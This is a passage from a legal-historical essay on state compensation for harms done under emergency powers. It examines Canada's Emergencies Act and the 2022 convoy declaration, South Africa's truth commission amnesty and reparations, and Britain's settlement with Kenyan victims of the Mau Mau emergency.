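Section 4 of Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) is the clearest legacy of the internment. It forbids emergency orders that detain or intern citizens or permanent residents because of their race, colour, religion, national or ethnic origin, age, sex or disability. Political belief is not on the list, so section 4 would not have helped the poets of 1970, and it does not protect foreigners without permanent residence. It also does not mention excluding people from an area or selling their houses, although the Charter of Rights and Freedoms,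 which did not exist in 1942, would now be an obstacle to doing either on the basis of race.

The same section forbids the cabinet from using emergency orders to alter the Act. A government therefore cannot declare an emergency and then cancel its duty to pay without persuading Parliament to change the law.

Parliament also replaced the old conclusive proclamation with a test. A national emergency must be urgent, critical and temporary, and no other Canadian law can be able to deal with it effectively. The first version of the bill left several powers to the cabinet's opinion, but Niemczak and Rosen report that, after criticism, the final text required the cabinet to believe "on reasonable grounds" that the conditions existed. The minister suggested that this wording would allow courts to review the decision. Thirty-six years later, a court reviewed such a decision and ruled against the government.

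Under the *Emergencies Act*, ministers must also ask both Houses of Parliament to confirm a declaration within seven sitting days of issuing it, and either House can end it by voting no. A public order emergency, the kind meant for threats to national security, lapses after 30 days unless the government renews it. A committee of both Houses reviews how officials use the powers. Within 60 days of the emergency's end, the cabinet must order an inquiry into the declaration and the measures, and the report must reach Parliament within 360 days of the emergency's end.

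### How the duty to compensate works

Part V of the *Emergencies Act* covers liability and compensation. Section 47 bars damages suits against ministers, officials and people providing services under an emergency order, as long as they acted in good faith. The Crown, however, remains as liable as it would have been without that protection. Victims can therefore still sue the Crown, and officials can make quick decisions in good faith without risking their own assets.

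Section 48 goes further, because it does not require a lawsuit. The minister "shall award reasonable compensation" to anyone who suffers "loss, injury or damage" because of what officials did, or purported to do, under the Act's emergency powers. This is a form of no-fault compensation, in which claimants must prove the harm and its cause but not that anyone acted wrongly.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an emergency order closes a street for two weeks and a café there loses $8,000. The owner applies to the minister the cabinet has put in charge of claims, and must prove the loss and show that the closure caused it. Before the minister can pay, the owner must sign a release giving up any right to sue the Crown over the emergency measures. If the cabinet has made a regulation capping awards at $3,000, the minister can offer no more than that. The owner then has three months to appeal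 to the Assessor, a Federal Court judge appointed for the purpose, who may award the full $8,000 despite the cap. The money comes from the Consolidated Revenue Fund, the government's main account. The Emergencies Act already authorises the payment, so the owner would not have to wait for an annual budget vote, as Japanese American survivors had to in 1989.

Gerard Lawless's claim for compensation failed because Ireland had lawfully suspended his right to liberty. Section 48 removes that obstacle by letting people harmed by an emergency measure apply for compensation whether or not the measure was lawful. It covers anything done under the Act and anything purportedly done under it, which includes measures that a court later finds exceeded officials' powers. On paper, this is very close to a legal version of the moral remainder, since the state owes a harmless person something even when it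 had no better option.

Critics whom Niemczak and Rosen summarise thought the scheme flawed because it gives the cabinet such wide power to make regulations. The cabinet may set claim deadlines, eligibility rules, methods for assessing loss and the cap. The Act expressly lets the Assessor ignore the cap, but not the eligibility rules, so a government that wanted to exclude an unpopular group would probably use those rules to do it.

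It is also unclear whether detention itself counts as a loss, since the Act does not define "loss, injury or damage". The French text of the 2022 regulations, which has equal legal force, refers to *dommages corporels ou matériels* (bodily or material damage). On that reading, someone who spent five months in a cell but was not hurt and had no wages to lose might get very little compensation.

The most important weakness may be that section 48 sets no deadline for the minister to decide a claim. The release must be on a form that the minister provides, and a claimant can appeal only a decision that the minister has made. A minister who issues no form and makes no decision can therefore hold up the whole procedure, at least until someone asks a court to order a decision.

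### The 2022 declaration

The first test came over protests against COVID-19 rules, which the Federal Court of Appeal described in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). On 28 January 2022, a convoy that began as a truckers' protest against a vaccination requirement reached Ottawa with thousands of people and hundreds of vehicles. It blocked the city centre for about three weeks. Many participants were peaceful, but residents endured constant horns and exhaust fumes, and there were reports of assaults and harassment. Other protesters blocked border crossings, including the Ambassador Bridge, the busiest crossing to the United States. At Coutts, Alberta, police seized 14 firearms and charged four people with conspiracy to murder.

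Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, Pierre Trudeau's son, declared a public order emergency on 14 February. The next day the cabinet banned people from joining or travelling to assemblies likely to breach the peace by seriously disrupting trade or interfering with infrastructure. It also ordered banks to freeze participants' accounts and report the participants to the police, with no warrant required. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration on 21 February by 185 votes to 151. The Senate was still debating it when the government ended the emergency two days later.

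The finance minister told Parliament that banks had frozen about 280 accounts, cards and credit lines worth some $7.9 million, according to openparliament.ca, a site that republishes parliamentary records. Nearly half the money belonged to one payment processor. The police said in a reply that they had given financial institutions the details of 18 individuals and 39 vehicles (openparliament.ca). A lawyer for the banks' association explained to a committee that the order made no exception for groceries or rent (openparliament.ca). A Finance official told the Parliament of Canada (2022) that banks began releasing accounts on 21 February and had released all of them by 24 February.

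Freezing accounts also affects spouses who share an account with a protester and people whose names a bank confuses with a protester's. MPs asked where these people could seek redress. Senator Leo Housakos pointed out in the Senate of Canada's *Authority Given to Financial Institutions* (2022) that the order barred them from suing a bank for obeying it. They could therefore seek redress only from the Crown, either through the courts or under section 48.

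Section 48 of the Emergencies Act should cover everyone harmed by the emergency measures, including the protesters themselves, since it applies to "any person". A minister could argue that reasonable compensation for someone who was breaking the law is nothing, and many Canadians would agree. That argument would be much harder to make about a protester's spouse. The Act gives nothing to residents kept awake by the horns, because their harm came from the protest rather than the emergency measures. Residents, businesses and workers in central Ottawa instead brought a class action over the convoy's conduct, as Law360 Canada's *Federal Court review of emergency declaration not redundant after Rouleau Inquiry report* describes.

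### The Rouleau inquiry

The inquiry barely started on time. The sixtieth day after the emergency ended was a Sunday, and the cabinet appointed Paul Rouleau, an Ontario appeal judge, the next day, 25 April 2022. His commission reviewed more than 85,000 documents and interviewed 139 people, according to Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada Response to the Public Order Emergency Commission Recommendations*. His report reached Parliament on 17 February 2023, 359 days after the emergency ended. By comparison, the American commission on internment began its work 35 years after the last camps closed.

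Rouleau concluded that the government had met the Act's high threshold, but he did not consider the factual basis overwhelming and thought reasonable people could disagree. He also criticised the lack of a clear way for people to get their accounts unfrozen.

The Act required an inquiry, but the government under investigation decided much of what the inquiry would examine. Alford (2023) argues that the cabinet steered the inquiry by writing its terms of reference, which included online misinformation and so directed attention towards the protesters. The argument has some merit, since Rouleau recommended that the government consult the commissioner about the terms in future, and the government replied that they should remain a matter for "the Government of the day". However, the terms did not stop Rouleau from examining the declaration at length.

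Access to evidence depended even more on cooperation. Ministers disclosed the information that had been before the cabinet, a step Public Safety Canada describes as voluntary, exceptional and only the fourth of its kind since 1867. But they withheld their legal advice on the central legal issue, whether the convoy met the definition of a threat to security. Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, and its former solicitor general avoided testifying by claiming parliamentary privilege in court, as meadowlakeNOW reported.

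Rouleau made 56 recommendations and asked for a response within a year, but he could not compel one, and the government missed the deadline. It promised to consult on the 22 recommendations that concerned the Act. None of the 22 was about compensation, which suggests that part of the law had received little attention. Parliament has not amended the Act since June 2023.

### The court rulings

Several civil liberties groups and individuals challenged the declaration in the Federal Court, including Edward Cornell and Vincent Gircys, whose accounts had been frozen. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley ruled that there had been no national emergency within the meaning of the Act and that the declaration was unreasonable. He admitted that he might have agreed with ministers if he had been at the table with them in February 2022, but the fuller record persuaded him otherwise.

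On 16 January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling. The main reason given in its summary, *2026 FCA 6*, is that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that a threat to national security existed, or that existing laws could not resolve the situation. The chronology supports the second point. Police had cleared the Ambassador Bridge with an ordinary injunction the day before the declaration, and on the day of the declaration they reopened two other Ontario crossings and made the arrests at Coutts under ordinary criminal law. Conditions in central Ottawa were worse, because the police there had been outnumbered for two weeks and had said so.

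The court also found two breaches of the Charter. The assembly ban infringed freedom of expression because it criminalized even participants who were not breaching the peace. The order to banks allowed unreasonable searches because it required them to report customers to the police on only a "reason to believe", without a warrant or a set procedure.

Rouleau's inquiry, which the government could not avoid holding, agreed with the government but probably helped the groups that won in court. Mosley let them use documents and testimony from it, which supplied evidence for the ruling against the government. The government also appealed against the decision to admit this material, and lost.

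The government asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear a further appeal. According to CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026), it argues that judges should ask whether officials acted reasonably in concluding that an emergency existed, given what they knew then. It says both courts instead asked whether reasonable grounds existed and answered with "20/20 hindsight". This is a serious point, because a cabinet facing a real danger has to act on incomplete reports. But a court that accepts whatever officials found convincing at the time is close to the *Korematsu* majority. On 22 October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case (CTV News, *Supreme Court to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act*, 2026).

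### Claims for money

The rulings awarded no damages because they came from applications for judicial review, in which the Federal Court can declare an act unlawful but cannot order compensation. People who wanted compensation had to sue separately or apply under section 48.

Some people sued, including Chris Barber, one of the convoy's organisers, who brought a claim against the federal government in February 2024, according to a news report that the blogger Amos (2024) reposted. It is unclear whether Barber or anyone else has obtained damages. Such claims are difficult even with a favourable ruling. In *Canada v. Power* (2024) the Supreme Court held that the state owes Charter damages for an unconstitutional statute only if the statute was clearly unconstitutional or resulted from bad faith or an abuse of power. If courts apply a similar test to emergency regulations, a plaintiff would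 have to show that the 2022 measures were much worse than a misjudgement, and Rouleau's finding would help the government argue that they were not.

Section 48 has no such test, which should make it the easier route. The Government of Canada's *Emergency Measures Regulations* (2022) mention it. They entitle tow-truck operators and others whom the government compelled to help clear the blockades to the current market price for their services. People who suffered any other loss may apply under Part V "and any regulations made under that Part, as the case may be". The regulations give no formula for these other losses, and the quoted wording leaves open whether any rules for Part V claims exist.

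It is unclear whether the cabinet ever made compensation regulations or whether any minister has ever paid a claim under section 48. In the spring of 2022, the Conservative MP Jeremy Patzer asked for details of every payment and every claim. The entry for his question in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #57 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session* reads only "Return tabled", meaning the government deposited its answer as a separate document. The debate went on for four years with little sign of any payments.

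There may be innocent reasons for this. Most accounts were frozen for a few days, so many losses would have been small, and some protesters may have preferred a lawsuit to a form. The release would have put off anyone with a strong case, because a person who accepted a modest award in 2022 would have given up the right to sue, and Mosley had not yet ruled that the declaration was unlawful. But many people probably also did not know they could apply. The American redress office had to search for survivors, whereas the Canadian Act does not require the government to tell anyone about section 48.

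Ministers put the declaration to a vote, ordered the inquiry and published its report within the Act's deadlines, without much prompting. Judicial review also worked, although it needed organisations that could pay for years of litigation. The terms of the inquiry, the disclosure of cabinet papers and the response to Rouleau's report depended on the government's goodwill, which it showed in part. Compensation is the Act's strongest promise, but it also depended on ministers, who faced no deadline and had little to gain by inviting claims.

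The Supreme Court's decision will not settle whether the spouse with the frozen account should be paid. Section 48 applies if the court sides with the government and the freeze was therefore lawful, but it also applies if the court upholds the rulings against the government, because officials purported to act under the Act.

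## South Africa's truth commission, amnesty and reparations

After apartheid, South Africa's first democratic parliament let people who had killed or tortured for political reasons apply for amnesty. Each amnesty also ended the victims' right to sue the perpetrator or the state. In return, the state accepted a duty of reparation but did not say how much it would pay. Most recognised victims eventually received a single grant of 30,000 rand (about $4,000 at the time), less than a third of what the country's truth commission had recommended.

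### The emergencies of the 1980s

Under apartheid, a white minority ruled South Africa and denied the black majority the vote. The Public Safety Act of 1953 let the head of state declare an emergency for up to a year if he thought the ordinary law inadequate, and make whatever regulations he considered necessary. The government declared an emergency under the Act in 1960, after police shot dead 69 people at Sharpeville. It declared another on 21 July 1985, the day after a mass funeral for four activists from the town of Cradock whom security policemen had murdered. That emergency covered only some districts and ended the following March. The government declared a nationwide emergency in June 1986 and renewed it every year until 1990.

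The emergency regulations allowed even the lowest-ranking policeman, soldier or prison guard to detain people without trial. Detainees had no automatic right to see a lawyer or their family, according to Coleman in *A Crime Against Humanity*, a collection of documents from groups that monitored detention. By November 1988 the authorities had held many detainees for more than 28 months.

Nobody knows exactly how many people were detained, because after June 1986 the government named only those it had held for over 30 days. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report* estimates that there were about 70,000 detentions between 1980 and 1990, under both the emergency regulations and the permanent security laws, and about seventy deaths in detention. The number of people detained was lower, because police detained some of them as many as ten times. Many of them were children. In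 April 1987, about a third of the roughly 4,200 people in emergency detention were 18 or younger.

About 75 to 80 per cent of detentions ended without a charge, and only 2 to 4 per cent led to a conviction. Those figures alone do not prove abuse, because governments use preventive detention against people they cannot convict. Canada also released most of those it arrested in October 1970. The choice of targets is better evidence of abuse. Amnesty International reported that on two days in August 1985 police arrested more than 800 Soweto pupils, some as young as seven, for being outside their classrooms during school hours. There was violence in the townships, but it is hard to see how arresting seven-year-olds could have been an honest attempt to find the people responsible.

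The government also made it hard for victims to sue. After the 1960 emergency, Parliament passed an Indemnity Act that protected the government and its officers from claims. In the 1980s, the emergency regulations barred civil and criminal proceedings against the state, its ministers and the security forces for acts done in good faith, and courts had to presume good faith unless the victim proved otherwise. Unlike Canada's Emergencies Act, the regulations protected the state as well as its officials. In effect, they promised protection in advance to the people who would do the harm.

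The indemnity did not cover torture, but detainees could rarely prove it because the only witnesses were usually the interrogators. Coleman's collection reports that a committee of detainees' parents gave the government 76 statements about abuse in the years before the emergencies. The police investigated 43 of the cases, and none led to a conviction. Detainees did better when an official was willing to testify. In September 1985 Wendy Orr, a young government doctor who examined prisoners in Port Elizabeth, obtained a court order forbidding the police there to assault detainees. Ten years later she joined the truth commission.

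### The commission and its three committees

The government and its opponents negotiated an end to apartheid in the early 1990s. Their interim constitution of 1993 ended with an epilogue that required Parliament to provide amnesty for political offences and recognised "a need for reparation but not for retaliation". In 1995, the year after Nelson Mandela became president, Parliament put the epilogue into effect by creating the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, chaired by Archbishop Desmond Tutu.

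The commission had to establish "as complete a picture as possible" of gross human rights violations by all sides between March 1960 and, after an extension, May 1994. The Act defined these as killing, abduction, torture and severe ill-treatment. The definition did not mention detention without trial, by far the most common emergency measure, so it did not clearly cover someone whom police had locked up for six months and then released unharmed.

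The commission divided its work among three committees. The Committee on Human Rights Violations took statements, held public hearings and decided who counted as a victim. The Committee on Amnesty, chaired by a judge, ruled on applications from perpetrators. The Committee on Reparation and Rehabilitation considered what victims should receive.

The amnesty committee could free a perpetrator from liability by granting an application, but the reparation committee could only make recommendations to the president, who then made his own to Parliament. Before anyone received a final grant, a joint committee of both houses had to consider the president's recommendations, Parliament had to approve the result, and the president had to issue regulations.

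To get amnesty, a policeman who had killed a detainee in 1986 had to disclose all the relevant facts and show that he had acted for a political objective. The amnesty committee considered factors including his motive, his orders and whether the killing was proportionate to its aim. It had to refuse anyone who had acted for personal gain or out of malice. The policeman did not have to apologise or express remorse. If he succeeded, prosecutors could not charge him, and the detainee's family could not sue him or the state. If he lied or never applied, he could still face trial. The commission received more than 7,000 applications, many of them from people already in prison, and refused most of them.

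### The AZAPO case

Four applicants challenged the amnesty in court in 1996: the Azanian People's Organisation (AZAPO), a black political party; the widow of Steve Biko, who had died in police custody in 1977; the brother of Griffiths Mxenge, a lawyer whom a police hit squad killed in 1981; and the son of Fabian and Florence Ribeiro, whom security forces killed in December 1986, during the nationwide emergency. They argued that the interim constitution gave everyone the right to have a court settle their legal disputes. They wanted the killers tried, and damages from both the killers and the state.

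South Africa's Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to the amnesty in *Azanian Peoples Organisation (AZAPO) and others v. President of the Republic* (1996). Judge Ismail Mahomed, writing for nine of the ten judges, accepted that amnesty "effectively obliterates" a victim's rights and that "every decent human being must feel grave discomfort" at seeing killers go free. But the epilogue that provided for amnesty was part of the constitution and had the same rank as the right to go to court, so the only issue was how far the amnesty could extend.

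Mahomed gave two reasons for ending criminal liability. First, the security forces had worked in secret, and many witnesses were dead or unwilling to talk, so without amnesty most families would have kept the right to a prosecution but nobody would have had the evidence to bring one. Making amnesty depend on full disclosure gave perpetrators a reason to provide that evidence. Second, he thought the old government might never have agreed to give up power if its members had expected to be punished. The first reason applied equally to damages claims against individuals, since perpetrators who expected to lose their property in a lawsuit would also keep quiet.

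The applicants' best argument was that leaving the state liable would not have stopped a policeman with a personal amnesty from talking, since he loses nothing if the government has to compensate his victims. Mahomed conceded that this was true in many cases. But he answered that apartheid had harmed millions of people who had no legal claim, and that Parliament was entitled to spend its limited funds on schools, housing and health care before it paid damages in full to the few who could sue. It could instead offer victims a broader kind of reparation, such as bursaries, surgery or a tombstone.

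Judge John Didcott agreed with the result, "rather reluctantly" on this point, and was not persuaded by the argument about money. He thought the fact that most victims had no claim was a poor excuse for taking claims away from those who did. Nobody had estimated what the claims would cost, and the state had owed these debts all along. He added that a policeman with amnesty would make an excellent witness in a suit against the state. He upheld the law partly because years of litigation would keep the conflict alive, and partly because he read the epilogue as committing the state to pay reparations. But he admitted that the Act gave victims no enforceable right to reparations, and that Parliament had chosen to "substitute the indeterminate prospect of reparations for the concrete reality of legal claims".

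Didcott seems right about the money. If a state can cancel its debts to victims because it has better uses for the funds, it can cancel almost any debt. But the court was deciding only whether the constitution permitted Parliament's choice, and the epilogue gave Parliament wide discretion.

The detentions and killings of the 1980s were mostly abuses, whatever the government called them. The amnesty is a better example of a justified wrong. If Mahomed was right, it was the best option the negotiators of the transition had, but it still took from Biko's widow something she had a right to. The constitution's epilogue acknowledged this moral remainder as a "need for reparation". Its drafters knew what they were asking of victims, but they left the amount of reparation to later politicians.

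The bargain was also only loosely an exchange. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission pointed out that relatively few of the people it recognised as victims had come to light through amnesty applications. Most had not lost a claim because of a particular amnesty, though many had probably lost one to time limits or lack of evidence. The commission refused to distinguish them from victims who had lost claims through amnesty, because it thought doing so would be divisive.

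### What the commission recommended and what the state paid

In 1998 the commission recommended that each victim receive between 17,029 and 23,023 rand a year for six years, depending on the size of the household and whether it was rural or urban. It based these amounts on a median household income of 21,700 rand a year, aiming roughly to give a family a modest but decent income. The programme would have cost about 2.9 billion rand.

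The government made small interim payments but took almost five years to decide on the rest. In April 2003 Mandela's successor, Thabo Mbeki, announced a single grant of 30,000 rand for each victim, and regulations followed in November. Under the commission's plan, a victim would have received between about 102,000 and 138,000 rand in total. Victims could not claim the difference in court, because the commission's plan was only a recommendation.

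The commission had identified 21,769 victims, according to *Claim your rightful TRC reparation*, an article in the government newspaper Vuk'uzenzele. Of these, 16,837 applied for reparations and 15,956 had received the grant by May 2010, at a cost of about 480 million rand. Almost 5,000 had not applied. Relatives of dead victims could claim, which was more generous than the American law of 1988. The Justice Department was still looking for claimants in February 2026, when *Victims of apartheid urged to claim R30,000 reparations* (Sidimba, 2026) reported a new appeal to listed victims and their families. The grant was still 30,000 rand, although prices had roughly tripled since 2003.

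Anyone the commission had not registered got nothing. Victims' groups call this the closed list. BusinessLIVE's *About 80000 apartheid victims denied access to proper compensation* (2017) reported an estimate by Khulumani, the largest of these groups, that about 80,000 people had missed out. The number comes from a campaigning organisation and is hard to check, but the list certainly has gaps. Judy-Anne Seidman, a Khulumani board member, said in GroundUp's *Nearly R2 billion for apartheid reparations is unspent* that some people had queued for days to give a statement before the commission turned them away, and that it had identified only 14 people as rape victims. Few women would have wanted to describe a rape to an official body in the 1990s, and keeping the list permanently closed penalises those who did not come forward.

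The government says Parliament approved reparations only for victims the commission identified, so the department has no power to pay anyone else. That may well be the law, but Parliament could change it. The Khulumani Galela Reparations Movement (2026), a group that has protested outside the Constitutional Court, has submitted legal arguments to the current judicial inquiry against limiting reparations to those victims.

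Much of the reparations money is unspent. The President's Fund, which pays the grants, held more than 1.5 billion rand in 2017 and later nearly 2 billion. It was also supposed to pay for projects in badly affected communities, but the justice minister admitted in 2022 that it had not carried out any (Daily Maverick (2022)). The fund has helped with some victims' education since 2014. Two billion rand would pay the standard grant to about 66,000 more people, most of those Khulumani says the state left out. Mahomed had allowed Parliament to limit reparations because the state needed the money for schools and houses, but the fund's balance has not been spent on these or on victims.

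### Whether truth commissions work

A defender of the exchange could reply that it secured a peaceful transition, which was worth more than any grant. The political scientist James Gibson found that more than 85 per cent of the black South Africans he surveyed thought the commission had done a reasonable job of telling families what had happened, giving an unbiased history and preventing further abuses. White respondents were much less satisfied. But Gibson published these findings in 2002, before victims knew how small the final grant would be.

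Researchers who compare countries disagree about whether truth commissions protect democracy or human rights. ICIP's review *Truth commissions impact assessment* (2017) describes an early study which found that Latin American countries with commissions had become more democratic. A later study it cites examined trials, commissions and amnesties together and found no evidence that commissions improve democracy. According to *What is a Truth Commission and Why Does it Matter?*, one reason for the conflict is that researchers disagree about which bodies count as truth commissions. The article finds more than 70 possible cases. A broad definition would even include the American commission on wartime internment, which was unrelated to a change of regime.

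Selection is a harder problem, because countries that set up truth commissions differ from those that do not, often in ways that also affect whether democracy survives. Coppock and Kaur (2021), in *Qualitative Imputation of Missing Potential Outcomes*, doubted that ordinary regression could correct for this. They took 63 countries that became democratic between 1980 and 2008, eight of which had a truth commission during the transition, and recorded whether authoritarian rule returned within ten years. Where the evidence allowed, they then used historical case studies to estimate, usually as a probability, what would have happened if a country had made the opposite choice. In 32 cases they thought the evidence too thin to guess, so they calculated the average effect under both the best and the worst assumptions about those countries.

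On average, a commission might reduce the chance of a return to authoritarian rule by 2 percentage points or increase it by as much as 49. The width of this range mainly reflects how little anyone knows, and the upper figure does not mean that commissions are dangerous. Most of the countries without a commission stayed democratic, so under the worst assumption a commission could only have done harm. Coppock and Kaur also asked specialists on each country for their judgments and received 20 replies, three of which directly contradicted Coppock and Kaur's own.

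For the eight countries that did have commissions, they estimated a reduction of 15 points. South Africa alone accounts for about 10 of those, because they estimated an 80 per cent chance that repression would have returned there without a commission. They relied on an earlier scholar's argument that a blanket amnesty would have led to revenge killings and that mass trials might have started a civil war. The argument is plausible, but it is one person's account of what would have happened, and it supports conditional amnesty at least as much as it supports hearings and a report.

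The evidence on amnesties and trials is somewhat better. *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) studied 111 democratic transitions in 89 countries between 1970 and 2010. It compared each country with itself over time and gave more weight to comparisons between countries that had been similarly likely to hold trials. When a country prosecuted more of the old regime's officials, its government later committed less torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment, and the association was stronger for guilty verdicts. Amnesties were not associated with a reduction in these abuses, but they were associated with better protection of civil and political rights, such as free speech. The study found little sign that trials set off mass violence in the short term, which was the danger South Africa's negotiators feared most.

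These are correlations, and a government strong enough to put generals on trial may also be strong enough to control its police. The average also conceals large differences between countries, and in South Africa the old army and police were still powerful in 1994. But the results are evidence against the assumption that South Africa had to choose between amnesty and trials. The 1995 Act allowed for both, with trials for anyone who did not earn amnesty by telling the truth.

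### The prosecutions that did not happen

The commission passed about 300 cases to the National Prosecuting Authority (NPA), and very few reached court. In 2005 the government adopted guidelines that allowed prosecutors to drop cases on grounds much like those for amnesty. A court struck down the guidelines in 2008. Vusi Pikoli, who led the NPA in the mid-2000s, later said under oath that politicians had interfered with the cases. Because of the failure to prosecute, perpetrators who had ignored the commission in effect received amnesty without having to disclose what they had done. This was also unfair to those who had confessed in public because they took the threat of prosecution seriously.

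In January 2025, 25 survivors and relatives of victims sued President Cyril Ramaphosa and his government. They included Lukhanyo Calata, whose father Fort was one of the four activists from Cradock. They asked for an inquiry into political interference and about 167 million rand in damages for the violation of their constitutional rights, partly to pay for investigations and memorials. The amnesty law had blocked suits over some of the original killings, but this was a new kind of claim, against the democratic state for its own failure to meet its obligations under the amnesty arrangement.

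Ramaphosa agreed to an inquiry within months and appointed Sisi Khampepe, a retired Constitutional Court judge who had served on the amnesty committee, to lead it. The two sides did not settle the claim for damages. Like the truth commission, the inquiry can only recommend to the president that the families be paid, and they are waiting for its recommendations.

Former leaders have resisted the inquiry or denied responsibility. In August 2026, the Constitutional Court dismissed an application by Mbeki and another former president, Jacob Zuma, to remove Khampepe (Thamm, 2026, *Ex-presidents fail in bid to remove Sisi Khampepe*). Mbeki has since denied any interference and blamed the prosecutors (Sokutu, 2026, *The NPA Should Take Full Responsibility for Failing TRC Victims and Families*). His former justice minister, Brigitte Mabandla, denied telling a senior prosecutor to halt the cases.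 Calata testified that John Jeffery, then deputy justice minister, had said in 2017 that the lack of prosecutions was part of a "negotiated settlement" from the early 1990s. Jeffery denies claiming there was such a compromise (allAfrica, 2026, *South Africa*).

The inquiry's report is due on 18 December 2026 (Diarra, 2026, *Khampepe Commission Tests South Africa's Rule of Law*). It will come too late to try the policemen who admitted taking part in the Cradock murders. The amnesty committee refused amnesty to six of them in 1999, which left them open to prosecution, but prosecutors never brought them to trial and all six have since died.

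## The British settlement with victims of the Kenya Emergency

The Kenyans whom colonial officers tortured in the 1950s had no vote in Britain, so their best route to redress was the English courts. Most victims of apartheid, by contrast, could vote after 1994 for or against the government that owed them reparations. In 2013 the British government paid 5,228 of the Kenyans about £2,700 each and expressed regret, but denied legal liability. A later action by some 40,000 other Kenyans failed.

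### The emergency and the camps

Mau Mau was an armed movement against British rule and the loss of land to white settlers. Most of its support came from the Kikuyu, Kenya's largest ethnic group. On 20 October 1952 the governor, Evelyn Baring, declared an emergency with the British cabinet's approval, and it lasted until January 1960. Mau Mau fighters killed more than 2,000 people, according to the British foreign secretary William Hague in *Statement to Parliament on settlement of Mau Mau claims*.

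Emergency regulations gave officials wide powers to detain suspects without trial. The High Court judge Richard McCombe (2011) recorded in *Mutua & Ors v The Foreign & Commonwealth Office* that the security forces detained 16,500 people in Nairobi in a single operation that began in April 1954. Interrogators graded detainees "white", "grey" or "black" in a process called screening, and moved them through a chain of camps until they seemed fit for release. By the end of 1955 the authorities had also forced more than a million Kikuyu into guarded villages behind barbed wire. At the height of the emergency the prison service held a daily average of 86,634 people, up from about 9,000 in 1952, and most of its new staff had no training. Hague later acknowledged that many detainees' links with Mau Mau were never proved.

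Officials used violence largely to get confessions. From late 1956, in the camps on the Mwea plain, they used what they called the dilution technique, separating a few detainees from the rest and using force on them until they cooperated. Detainees who had already confessed helped. According to a police letter quoted in *Mutua & Ors v FCO* (2012), new arrivals who denied having taken the Mau Mau oath usually got "a good beating up", and those who still refused to confess had to run in circles with buckets of stones on their heads. About 80 per cent confessed on the first day. In March 1959, 11 men died at the Hola camp after guards beat them under a plan to force them to work.

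No court has decided whether this amounted to a system of torture. The British government argued that the authorities investigated abuses and sometimes prosecuted them, and a former prisons commissioner who inspected the camps reported in 1956 that he had found no rough handling. But the colony's own complaints committee was receiving reports of abuse at the same time. Terence Gavaghan, who ran the dilution technique at Mwea, wrote in 1959 that the government had chosen him for "a certain degree of ruthlessness" and that senior officials knew his methods. Gavaghan feared prosecution, so he had a motive to spread the blame. The letter from the policeman who described the beatings is stronger evidence because he had no such motive.

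Officials also avoided finding out more. In December 1953 General George Erskine, the British commander, hoped London would not send an independent inquiry because "the revelation would be shattering". In January 1955 the colonial government announced a general amnesty, although its attorney-general had advised that atrocities were not a proper subject for an indemnity. An inquiry into the screening camps then declined to examine individual cases because they dated from before the amnesty. Unlike South Africa's amnesty, which was a way of getting perpetrators to talk, Kenya's gave officials a reason not to investigate.

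### Whose debt it was

In June 2009 five elderly Kenyans sued the Foreign and Commonwealth Office through the London law firm Leigh Day. One of them, Paulo Nzili, had been castrated in detention. Wambugu Wa Nyingi had lain unconscious among the corpses at Hola until a doctor noticed he was alive. Jane Muthoni Mara had been sexually assaulted during an interrogation. The other two were Ndiku Mutua, after whom the case is named, and Susan Ngondi.

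The British government asked the court to dismiss the case without a trial. It argued that the torturers had worked for the colonial government in Nairobi, which was legally separate from the government in London even though the Queen was head of both. It also argued that the new Kenyan state had taken over the colonial government's liabilities at independence in December 1963, so anyone tortured in a British camp should have sued Kenya.

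In July 2011 McCombe accepted that part of the argument. Somebody had to inherit the colonial government's ordinary debts and legal claims, such as those from road accidents, and he held that they had passed "seamlessly" to the new government. He saw no legal reason to treat torture differently. The claimants cited French decisions that Algeria had not inherited liability for claims over the suppression of its revolt. McCombe thought these decisions seemed to depend on the agreements between France and Algeria and did not prove a general rule. The ruling is legally coherent, but the French approach seems fairer, because under the English one the Kenyan taxpayers paying for the torture would have included its victims.

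The case survived because the claimants also argued that Britain was liable for what it had done itself. In June 1953 two British ministers had put Erskine in full command of all security forces in Kenya, and he answered to London. In July 1957 the colonial secretary had approved, by telegram, a proposal for using force on detainees at Mwea. The British government replied that it had done all this as part of the government of Kenya. McCombe thought it at least arguable that Britain had pursued its own aims and could have stopped the torture. English courts refuse to admit evidence obtained by torture, and he suggested that it might be "dishonourable" for them to turn away a claim that the government had negligently failed to prevent torture. He stressed that he was deciding only that the claim should go to trial, not that the government was liable.

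### The missing boxes

The argument about Britain's own role depended on what officials in London had known and ordered, and many of the relevant papers had been missing for decades. Before independence, colonial officials sorted their files under a general policy of withholding from a new government anything that "might embarrass Her Majesty's Government". They destroyed some files, including interrogation reports and complaints about prisons, and sent others to Britain.

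The historian David Anderson, a witness for the claimants, told the court that about 300 boxes had left Kenya and that he could not find out what had happened to them. A first search by the Foreign Office found nothing. In January 2011, after an official asked again, staff at Hanslope Park, a government site in Buckinghamshire, reported that they seemed to have the boxes. The 294 boxes held about 1,500 files, and the national archive had refused them three times. Another thirteen boxes, which held top secret papers, had become separated from the rest, and officials had destroyed them sometime after a review in the 1980s.

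The Hanslope files included complete minutes of the War Council, on which the British commanders sat, and the papers of the complaints committee, which officials had routinely sent to London. McCombe thought the claims were triggered mainly by the publication in 2005 of histories by Anderson and Caroline Elkins, who had worked from archives that were already open. But the new files filled gaps in the evidence and helped the claimants address the next obstacle, that their claims were about fifty years late.

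### The time limit

In England people normally have three years to sue for a personal injury, and the claimants' time ran out in the early 1960s. Section 33 of the Limitation Act 1980 lets a judge waive the limit if that would be fair, after weighing the reasons for the delay and its effect on the evidence. The judge cannot waive it for injuries suffered before June 1954, so Nyingi could not claim for his first eighteen months of ill-treatment.

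By the hearing in July 2012, Mutua had withdrawn and Ngondi had died. As cross-examination of each of the other three began, the government's barrister said that the government did not dispute that the colonial administration had tortured them. The government still maintained that a fair trial was impossible, because Baring, the three commanders and the three colonial secretaries were dead and could not explain what they had written.

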